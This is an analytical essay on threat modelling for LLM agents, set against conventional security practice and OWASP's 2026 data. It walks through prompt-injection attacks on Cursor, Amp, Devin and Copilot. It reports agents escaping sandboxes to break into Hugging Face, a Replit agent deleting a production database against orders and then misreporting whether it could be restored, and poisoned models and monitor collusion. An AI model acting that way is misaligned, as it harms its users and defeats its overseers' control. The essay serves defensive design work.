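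Attack success rates have fallen a long way since he wrote this, at least in published tests, but the lower rates don't refute him. A prepared statement stops a search term from changing the command however cleverly the attacker writes it, and no measured success rate, even 0.2%, provides that kind of guarantee.

His contrast is sharpest for SQL, but flaws in conventional software don't always have such a complete fix. He also mentions buffer overflows, in which an attacker writes data past the end of a program's storage space and may get the computer to run it as code. One defence, data execution prevention, marks areas of memory so that the computer won't run their contents. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) claims only that this makes an attack "more difficult".

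The comparison with SQL also remains useful for the system around the model. A CaMeL program works rather like a prepared statement, with an address taken from untrusted mail as one of its values. Without a policy, CaMeL won't stop an attacker from supplying his own address, just as a prepared statement won't stop a customer from typing someone else's account number.

David C recommends ordinary software controls that restrict what the system can do, and passes on a rule from a discussion on the social network X. Under this rule, when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's email, an assistant would lose access to the mailbox, because the stranger has none. It could no longer read the clinic's letter, so it would have to summarise each message separately. This would be safe but rather limiting, since the assistant could not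 compare messages from different people.

SQL injection has a complete fix, but the attack still works where developers fail to use it. David C dates the first descriptions of the attack to the 1990s and its peak to around 2010. It took a decade of breaches to bring about better defaults and habits. He says SQL injection is now rare in websites, but Padilla's tests in July 2026 still found MCP servers that let outsiders inject database commands.

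### Cryptography that expects mistakes

Cryptographers learned earlier than most to expect careless developers. *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that checked apps against six basic rules, such as not writing a secret key into the code. Of the 11,748 apps it analysed, 88% broke at least one rule.

One common mistake was to encrypt data in ECB mode, which turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks and so leaves patterns visible. Android programmers could make this mistake without choosing ECB, because the usual software library defaulted to it when they asked for the standard cipher AES without naming a mode.

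Better defaults can prevent such mistakes, and cryptographers have gone further by designing encryption that stays mostly safe when a developer gets it wrong. Many methods require a nonce, a number that the program must never use twice with the same key. In a common design, the key and the nonce together produce a stream of random-looking bits, S, and the program combines S with the message M. The symbol ⊕ stands for combining two strings bit by bit, in such a way that combining with the same string twice cancels out. If a careless developer uses one nonce for two messages, then:

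C₁ = M₁ ⊕ S and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ S, so C₁ ⊕ C₂ = M₁ ⊕ M₂

An eavesdropper who has both encrypted messages can remove S without knowing the key. If he knows or guesses one message, he can read the other.

In *Deterministic Authenticated-Encryption*, Rogaway and Shrimpton (2006) proposed a design that resists this mistake. The program computes a short value V from a secret key, the nonce and the entire message, then uses V to produce the stream. If the developer repeats a nonce with a different message, V will almost certainly be different, and so will the stream. An eavesdropper learns only whether somebody has encrypted exactly the same message twice. However, the program has to read the whole message before it can encrypt the first byte, which is awkward for uses such as live video.

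Nonce-misuse-resistant encryption still fails if the developer hard-codes the key into the app, where anyone who reverse-engineers the app can find it. Egele and colleagues found many apps with hard-coded keys. A misuse-resistant design protects against a particular mistake that its designers foresaw, and so does a read-only mail tool.

The Common Criteria profiles include the assumption that the people in charge will be careful, whereas the designers of misuse-resistant encryption assumed that some programmers would be careless. Both views are part of conventional security, so the assumption of developer misuse predates language models.

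### Microsoft's contrast with deterministic software

Microsoft's February 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, draws a sharper contrast with conventional software. It says traditional threat modelling developed around deterministic software, with known code paths and predictable inputs and outputs. In AI systems, according to the guidance, the same input can produce different outputs, models tend to follow any instructions they find, and tools and memory let one failure spread to other parts of the system.

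*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier surveys of web security generally assume deterministic processing and clear trust boundaries.

But Microsoft also claims that traditional threat modelling "assumes that risks can be 100% mitigated", and its earlier publications contradict this. In 1999 Kohnfelder and Garg told product teams that it was often reasonable not to address denial of service, if they identified each case and explained why. In 2006 Hernan and colleagues told designers to repeat the process until they were comfortable with the remaining threats. Hernan and colleagues also admitted, no less pessimistically than Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, that nobody could prove a design secure, because components that are safe separately may not be safe together.

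The best evidence for Microsoft's claim is another of its own articles, *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012). In it, a consultant writes that if a threat matters, it "must be mitigated", and he continues until he has addressed every category for every element of the diagram. Mitigating a threat usually means reducing it, and the consultant found insecure designs in every system he examined for customers. Some teams may well have taken his account to mean that they could eliminate every risk.

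Other parts of the contrast are exaggerated too. Dolev and Yao's saboteur can send anything he likes, so not all conventional threat models assumed predictable input. In most AI products, the model's parameters stay fixed until the vendor replaces the model, although Microsoft describes AI systems as adaptive because they learn from data. Microsoft's comparison table also lists only downtime, unauthorised access and corrupted data as harmful outputs of traditional systems, which leaves out the harm that software in cars and medical devices can cause.

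The guidance is more persuasive about rare failures. A behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a popular product. Microsoft concludes that teams should stop multiplying impact by likelihood and let impact decide which risks come first. The example doesn't quite support this, because multiplying still works if teams account for the number of interactions. With five billion interactions a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens 5,000 times, and multiplying the harm from each failure by 5,000 reflects the scale of the risk.

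Twenty years earlier, Hernan and colleagues had given a better reason to distrust small probabilities: an attacker can deliberately create the conditions that trigger a one-in-a-billion flaw.

Microsoft's recommended controls include least privilege, lists of permitted connections, human approval and checks on output. Designers choose them on the assumption that the model may misunderstand what people want, which covers both hallucination and adversarial input. The section on accidental misuse is about users, who may trust the system too much or use its answers for the wrong purpose. Developers' mistakes appear only indirectly, for instance in a warning that unexamined trust builds up in the software that assembles prompts. Most of the controls would have been familiar in 1975. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter page on the same approach, acknowledges that the controls make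 systems slower, more complex and more work to run.

### PHANTOM-B

Adam Shostack, who co-wrote the 2006 STRIDE article, has since adapted the idea to language models. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) lists eight threats whose initials spell the name. The table applies each threat to the email assistant and gives the closest of the three assumptions.

| Threat | A question about the email assistant | Nearest assumption |
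|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | What could a line in a stranger's email make it do? | Adversarial input |
| Hallucination | What happens if it gives the wrong day for the dentist? | Hallucination |
| Anthropomorphization | Did we expect it to obey "keep this private" because a person would? | Developer misuse |
| Non-explainability | Could we find out why it forwarded the letter? | None directly |
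| Training issues | Did its training text contain errors, or material that somebody planted? | Hallucination or adversarial input |
| Over-reliance | Does anyone check its work before it takes effect? | Developer misuse |
| Missing security engineering | Did anyone review the mail tool's permissions? | Developer misuse |
| Biases | Does it treat some people's messages as less urgent because of their names? | None directly |

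All three assumptions are therefore on the list, including developer misuse, which threat models for agents most often omit. Shostack gives an example from his own training courses of a developer relying too much on a language model while threat modelling. A student called a system diagram drawn by the model "pretty good", although it contained no trust boundaries and the class had just discussed why they matter.

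PHANTOM-B is for the parts of a system that call a language model, and STRIDE still applies to the whole system. Shostack intends the eight threats as prompts for thinking and doesn't require every discovery to fit one of them. A designer therefore doesn't have to categorize the dentist's appointment, which would be hard to place in STRIDE. This flexibility also helps with attacks that don't look like commands. In one of his examples, an expense claim includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve her employees' unusual expenses than to argue.

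The list is short because Shostack leaves out all defences, which he thinks change too quickly, and he rates his own tool low on detail. It is hard to know whether teams find more problems with it than with STRIDE alone. Hernan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that nobody had a well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model, and Shostack offers no such measurement now. He recommends trying it. (His remark that language models are "shockingly bad at math" no longer fits the strongest ones.)

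### Three standards for one car

Carmakers handle accidents, misuse and attacks under separate international standards, and their arrangement is a useful contrast to a joint threat model.

| Standard | What it covers | Example in a car | Closest failure in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronic systems, from broken hardware or faulty software | The brake controller crashes | A bug in the reference monitor |
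| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as built but not well enough, and foreseeable misuse | A camera mistakes a person on a poster for a pedestrian, or a driver stops watching the road | A hallucination, or a user who approves without reading |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on electronic systems | Somebody sends false commands over the car's wireless connection | A prompt injection |

Hallucination fits the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 better than ISO 26262. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a controller crashing, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design is inadequate. A model that invents an address is an example of the latter.

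Developer misuse does not fit a single category in this scheme. A coding error in the monitor is a fault under ISO 26262. The unnecessary send function works correctly, so it looks more like a gap in the specification, which ISO 21448 covers. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse of a feature, and deliberate developer misuse likewise needs separate treatment here.

The separation makes sense because the three problems require different evidence. Under ISO 26262, engineers classify a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver could still avoid it. They can estimate, for example, how often a car drives in the rain. Past frequency is much less useful for predicting what a determined attacker will do, so under ISO/SAE 21434 engineers rate how feasible an attack would be, based on factors such as the time, skill and equipment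 required.

But dividing the work between standards can leave some failures unaddressed. A car's camera might misread a stop sign because of mud, which is a matter for ISO 21448, or because somebody put stickers on the sign to deceive the camera, which is an attack. The weakness in the camera may be the same in both cases, and two teams could each leave it to the other. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 tries to prevent this by requiring companies to maintain communication between safety and cybersecurity engineers.

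### What merging safety and security gains and loses

Safety engineers traditionally deal with accidents and security engineers with attacks. A joint threat model for an agent merges their work. The main benefit, as the stop sign example shows, is that engineers can deal with a problem without first deciding which group is responsible for it. The case for merging is stronger for agents than for cars, because the same restriction on a mail tool limits the harm from both an address the model invented and one an attacker injected, while a stronger brake controller does nothing against a hacker.

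The merger can also hide conflicts between safety and security. When an electronic door lock loses power, a safety engineer usually wants the door to open so that people can escape a fire, and a security engineer wants it to stay shut. If the email assistant's monitor crashes, the secure response is to block every action. That is fine for outgoing mail, but the user may depend on the assistant to alert her to an urgent message from the clinic. If the threat model specifies only "fail safely", the developer has to guess which response is intended.

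Safety and security also differ in when they disclose problems. A safety engineer who finds a dangerous defect wants to warn everyone at once, while security researchers often keep a weakness secret until the vendor has fixed it, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak. A company that files hallucinations and injections in the same system needs to decide which practice applies, and may have to do so before it knows the cause.

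Merging the causes into a single risk score is the most dangerous way to combine them, because adding the rate of random errors to the success rate of attacks produces a number that looks precise but is wrong once an attacker chooses a target. It seems best to use one list of harms and one set of controls on what the agent can do, but to estimate and test each cause separately. The carmakers' division into three standards is a good model for the tests, though three standards would be excessive for an email assistant.

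### New, inherited or a matter of degree

Singh and colleagues tried to match the ten risks in OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications to entries in CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. They found counterparts for every risk except misinformation. Excessive agency, for example, corresponds to missing authorisation. One of the entries for prompt injection, however, is itself specific to language models.

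A match in the catalogue suggests that much of a joint threat model comes from conventional software security, though the old remedy may not work, as with prompt injection. Distrust of outside input, least privilege, complete mediation, fail-safe defaults and the acceptance that some risk will remain all predate language models by decades. The expectation that developers will make mistakes also comes from conventional security, but was never applied consistently there.

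Several other differences are matters of degree. Ordinary bugs can be hard to reproduce, and hallucinations are often harder to correct. Programmers have always misunderstood specifications, but a system prompt in everyday English is easier to misunderstand. Conventional systems also fail where components connect, and an agent that chooses its own sequence of tool calls can connect them in ways its developer never considered.

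A language model seems to be a new kind of component because it reads hostile text, chooses actions that run with the user's access rights, and has no reliable internal boundary between reading instructions and following them. Macros, the small programs inside office documents, came close to this in conventional software, and Kohnfelder and Garg already listed them as a way to leak data. A user can switch macros off and still read the document, but a language model has no equivalent switch because it reads an email and picks up any instructions in it by the same process.

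## What do incidents show, and which failures do the three assumptions miss?

Earlier editions of OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications relied on a vote among practitioners. For the 2026 edition, published in early August, OWASP also collected real incidents and compared them with the vote. The results differed most for prompt injection and misinformation, the entries closest to adversarial input and hallucination.

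### A vote and 6,639 incidents

OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by Invicti, a company that sells security tools. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the incidents came from public databases of known software flaws and from a database of harms involving AI. Software classified the incidents. The practitioners' vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement.

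| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | How the vote and the incidents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Voters put it first, but incidents alone would have left it outside the top ten |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | They agreed closely |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Both supported a higher rank |
| Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing resources) | 10 | 6 | Practitioners' concern about costs drove the rise |
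| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Voters put it near the bottom, incidents near the top |

Prompt injection therefore ranks first entirely because of the vote. OWASP attributes the low number of incidents to a "defense effect". It argues, in a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, that teams fight injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database.

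This is plausible, but the count alone can't confirm it. The number of recorded incidents is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the share of successes that somebody notices and publishes. With invented numbers, three very different situations produce the same record:

| Situation | Attempts | Share that succeed | Share noticed and published | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
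| Strong defences | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 10% | 10 |
| Few attackers | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Attacks that victims miss | 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.01% | 10 |

OWASP's explanation corresponds to the first row. Invicti goes too far in concluding that low counts mean the defences are working. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, still finds that prompt injection is a main way into companies' AI systems when it tests them, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. That would be surprising if good defences fully explained the low counts. Real attackers use injection too. In March 2026, Mandiant responded to break-ins by TeamPCP, a group whose techniques included injections against programming assistants and security scanners.

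The way people classify incidents may also hide injections. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes OWASP's ten risks as arranged in three layers. Attacks enter through injection, the supply chain or poisoned data. Weaknesses such as excessive agency and improper output handling amplify them, and the damage appears as disclosure, runaway consumption or misinformation. EchoLeak, the attack on Copilot, passed through all three layers. A report that described only the leaked data might be classified as disclosure, even though the attack began with an injection.

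Advait Patel, an engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, sees the vote as a measure of what practitioners worry about and the incident data as a measure of what has caused real harm. He overstates what the incident data measures, because a vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak, for example, has an entry although there is no evidence that anyone stole data with it. Other failures never get an entry. Open WebUI, for instance, declines reports in which the model only misused a tool it was allowed to use. When Sarker and Imran (2026) set out to examine 295 security advisories on GitHub, they were similarly unclear whether conventional disclosure captures risks that pass through a model.

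Wrong answers are easier to count than prompt injections, because nobody is trying to hide them and a database of AI harms is likely to collect them. OWASP's misinformation entry is also wider than hallucination, because it includes errors caused by ambiguous prompts and biased data. The incidents show that models cause trouble without an attacker and that practitioners probably underestimate this, but not how much more often it happens than injection.

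The rise of excessive agency is good evidence for the assumption of developer misuse, which threat models most often omit. The vote and the incidents both support this finding, so it doesn't depend on which one you trust. But an incident in this category shows only that a system allowed too much, not whether somebody was careless or granted the permission for a good reason.

OWASP also limits the ranking to models that work as components inside an application. It refers readers to a separate list, first published in December 2025, for models that act through tools and keep memories between sessions. Both lists apply to the email assistant.

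### Eleven attacks that began with hostile input

By contrast, all eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* started with adversarial input, and none needed a hallucination. The table groups them by what the developers got wrong, and this grouping is partly a matter of judgement.

| Developers' contribution | Attacked products |
|---|---|
| A check had a gap, or somebody had switched it off | Claude Code, Cursor |
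| The agent could change its own settings or memory | Amp, ChatGPT's macOS app |
| Other software displayed or ran the model's output unsafely | DeepSeek, Microsoft Copilot, command-line tools |
| A tool could do far more than its job required | Devin (exposed files) |
| No specific mistake, but very broad access | Devin (leaked passwords), ChatGPT Operator, an agent that operates a computer |

The attack on Cursor used a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking programming work. When Cursor read the ticket, it leaked secrets from the code or from the developer's computer. The attack worked only if the developer had turned off approval for the Jira connection or for the agent's actions in general.

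Amp, another programming agent, could edit the file that listed the commands it was allowed to run without asking. An injection got it to add malicious commands to the list. The list was supposed to restrict the agent, so it belonged to the trusted computing base, and the agent should not have been able to edit it.

The AI agent Devin had a testing tool that could open any port on its machine to the internet. A hostile web page got the agent to start a web server that exposed all its files, then use the tool to open that server's port. A narrower tool would have been enough for testing.

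A mistake is harder to identify in the last row of the table. Instructions on a web page directed one agent to click a button, which copied a malicious command, and then to open a terminal and paste it in. An agent that operates a computer like a person needs to be able to click, copy and paste. OWASP might still call this excessive autonomy, since nobody had to approve the command.

All eleven attacks needed adversarial input, and eight arguably also needed a specific developer mistake. The paper instead classifies the attacks by the security principles they violated. Its table lists an information flow failure for all eleven and a least privilege failure for six. These counts are probably too low, because the table lists two violated principles for Cursor while the description lists four.

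The collection can't show how common such attacks are, because ten of its eleven examples come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, who looks for injections. His blog, Embrace The Red, is also listed among the paper's author affiliations. The examples demonstrate what was possible in real products. OWASP's data contains comparatively few injections and plenty of misinformation, but much of that difference probably comes from how the two collections were assembled.

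### Two failures without an attacker

Mandiant's 2026 report on AI risk describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop. Help Net Security reports that the agent made more than 15,000 calls to other services in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges, and disrupted ongoing business transactions.

Nobody attacked the agent, but it is unclear whether it hallucinated, because the article doesn't say what started the loop. The model may have wrongly concluded that each call had failed, or a bug in the surrounding software may have kept repeating the request. In either case, the developers had not set an effective limit. A spending cap of $500 would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls.

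A reference monitor that judged each call separately might not have helped, since each of the 15,000 calls may have been ordinary. The policy would have had to count the calls. Rate limits are therefore more important than they seemed in the case of the clinic's letter, where a single message caused all the damage.

A case from July 2025 is harder to classify. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported publicly that the agent had deleted his production database, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. The database contained records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to restore it.

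The false statement about restoring the data was a hallucination. The deletion also shows a developer's mistake, because Lemkin's ban existed only as text in the conversation and the agent had enough access to delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the platform would automatically separate test databases from live ones. This separation applies the principle of least privilege and would protect live data whatever had gone wrong in the model.

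But the word "hallucination" doesn't fit the deletion itself well. The agent may have acted on a false belief about the database, or it may have put finishing the job ahead of the ban. Its later explanation is weak evidence for either, since a model can give a plausible account of its behaviour that has little to do with the cause.

### Agents that went beyond their task

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face removes most of this ambiguity. Hugging Face hosts models and data for other AI developers. OpenAI was running agents in internal training and tests, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work in its own sandbox with restricted network access. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which draws on OpenAI's report, the agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate and get round the network restrictions.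 While pursuing their test tasks, and with no outside attacker directing them, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Hallucination doesn't explain this, because breaking into a well-run company takes a long series of correct conclusions, even if some agents may have made factual errors along the way. Adversarial input doesn't explain it either, unless the term covers messages between agents. Those messages might explain why any later agents joined, but not why the first ones began.

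Developers' mistakes played a part. The package service could send requests to the internet on the agents' behalf, so blocking the agents' direct connections did not achieve complete mediation. Agents in separate runs could also communicate by writing to shared storage. These mistakes let the agents get out but don't explain why they tried to.

The incident therefore suggests a fourth assumption: the model itself may violate limits set by its operator. Developers train models to complete tasks, and a model that has become very good at overcoming obstacles may try to get around a restriction too, even without malice or a wish to escape.

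A model that does this poses a different danger from one that makes random errors. If the email assistant invents an address, that address is unlikely to exploit a bug in the monitor. An agent pursuing a goal can try one route after another and learn from each failure, much as an outside attacker does, but it starts inside the system with working tools and credentials.

The risk grows with the number of agents. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular gap, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the agents can also exchange messages, one that finds the gap can share it with the rest.

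### Is it enough to distrust the model?

In principle, a design that treats the model as untrusted already covers the fourth assumption. The guarantee in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* holds whatever the model's aims, as long as the monitor, policy and isolation are all correct.

However, many designs treat only the model's input as untrusted. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the plan, and FIDES can permit an important action as long as no untrusted data influenced it. If the planning model exceeded the user's request without any hostile text prompting it, the action could pass as trusted, and only a policy about the action itself would stop it. Meta's Rule of Two has the same gap, because it allows an agent wide powers if it reads only trusted data.

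Other safeguards weaken too. Some designers use a second copy of a model to watch the first, but in the OpenAI incident, agents in supposedly separate runs communicated with each other, so a designer can't assume the second copy would report the first. A person who approves the agent's actions may be relying on the agent's own description of them. A log that the agent can write to is not good evidence of what it did. Designers can fix each of these weaknesses, for instance by having ordinary software write the approval request and the log, but a designer who expected only hallucinations might not see the need.

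A stronger objection, for which the paper cites the cryptographer Matthew Green, is that a capable enough agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. The paper replies that the OpenAI incident shows that the principles were applied incompletely, not that containment is ineffective in general. If the package service had been unable to make arbitrary requests, and the runs had shared no storage that agents could write to, the agents would not have had the routes they used.

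That is right about those routes, but the argument would fit almost any escape, because investigators can nearly always name a principle that somebody failed to apply fully. Designers need to know how often a competent team applies the principles without leaving a gap that an agent can find. The paper concedes that building and checking such systems is difficult, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. OpenAI presumably had more expertise and more reason to be careful than most companies that deploy agents.

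Distrusting the model logically covers the fourth assumption, but that assumption still changes how much work the designer has to do. A monitor has to handle ordinary requests correctly to contain random errors. If the model is searching for a way out, the monitor and every service the agent can reach have to withstand requests that nobody would make by accident.

The incident also gives designers a reason to care about the model's behaviour as well as the defences around it, because a model that usually respects its limits will test those defences less often. The paper accepts that well-behaved models reduce the burden on other defences, but argues that security shouldn't depend on good behaviour. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for these tests, so the incident is weaker evidence about the models that customers use.

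### Poisoned models and malicious users

A poisoned model is one whose training data or parameters somebody has tampered with so that it misbehaves in certain circumstances. OWASP's 2026 list ranks data and model poisoning fifth and the supply chain fourth. According to SC Media, the supply chain category includes outside models and adapters, which are add-ons that change a model's behaviour.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts before the system runs. Adversarial input, as used here, is something the finished model reads, and threat models such as the one in *Beyond Handcrafted Security* assume that nobody has altered the parameters. If the email assistant ran on a poisoned model, it might summarise mail correctly for months until a message contained a particular phrase, and tests without that phrase would not reveal the problem.

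A read-only mail tool limits what a model can do whether or not the model is poisoned, but it doesn't help developers detect the poisoning. To do that, they need to know where the model came from and who could have changed it, and none of the three assumptions would lead them to ask.

The three assumptions cover malicious users better, since a user who tries to manipulate the model is supplying adversarial input. Help Net Security describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal code-management assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The testers gave it an access token for their own GitHub account, and the assistant copied sensitive internal code there because GitHub was an approved site. The policy should have approved only the company's own GitHub account.

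User approval offers no protection when the user is the attacker, and a threat model that assumes honest users misses this case. A shared assistant therefore needs limits that its users can't waive, or approval from somebody else.

Some users use the system to harm others rather than attack the system itself. Google's threat-intelligence group has observed attackers using models to look for flaws in software. An assistant could help them without exposing its own data or violating its policy, so the provider's usage rules and monitoring have to address this misuse.

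### The case for a shorter list

The fourth assumption would change nothing in the rebuilt email assistant. The assistant can't send mail or load outside images, so a model that tried to leak the clinic's letter would fail for the same reasons as one that invented an address. In narrow systems like this, a designer who has planned for the first three assumptions already has most of the safeguards the fourth would require.

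Each assumption added to a threat model also takes attention from the others, and developer misuse already gets too little. A small company would be wrong to spend time on rogue models before checking its mail tool's permissions.

The failures are also hard to tell apart in practice. Nobody could say with confidence whether Replit's agent misunderstood the ban or disregarded it, and the remedy was the same either way, so a threat model that required the team to decide would waste their time.

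These arguments favour widening the first assumption over adding a fourth. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded its list, suggests that security should assume AI will "sometimes fail or be fooled". "Fail" can include ignoring a limit as well as stating a falsehood. If the first assumption were that the model may request any action for any reason, hallucination would become its most common example, and there would still be only three assumptions.

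However, developers can easily agree to the wider wording, "any reason", and then forget it. A developer who pictures a confused model will probably build for a confused model. The agents in the OpenAI incident could communicate across separate runs and had an indirect route to the internet. For agents like these, it seems worth listing the fourth assumption separately, so that somebody has to test whether the sandbox would hold against an agent trying to escape.
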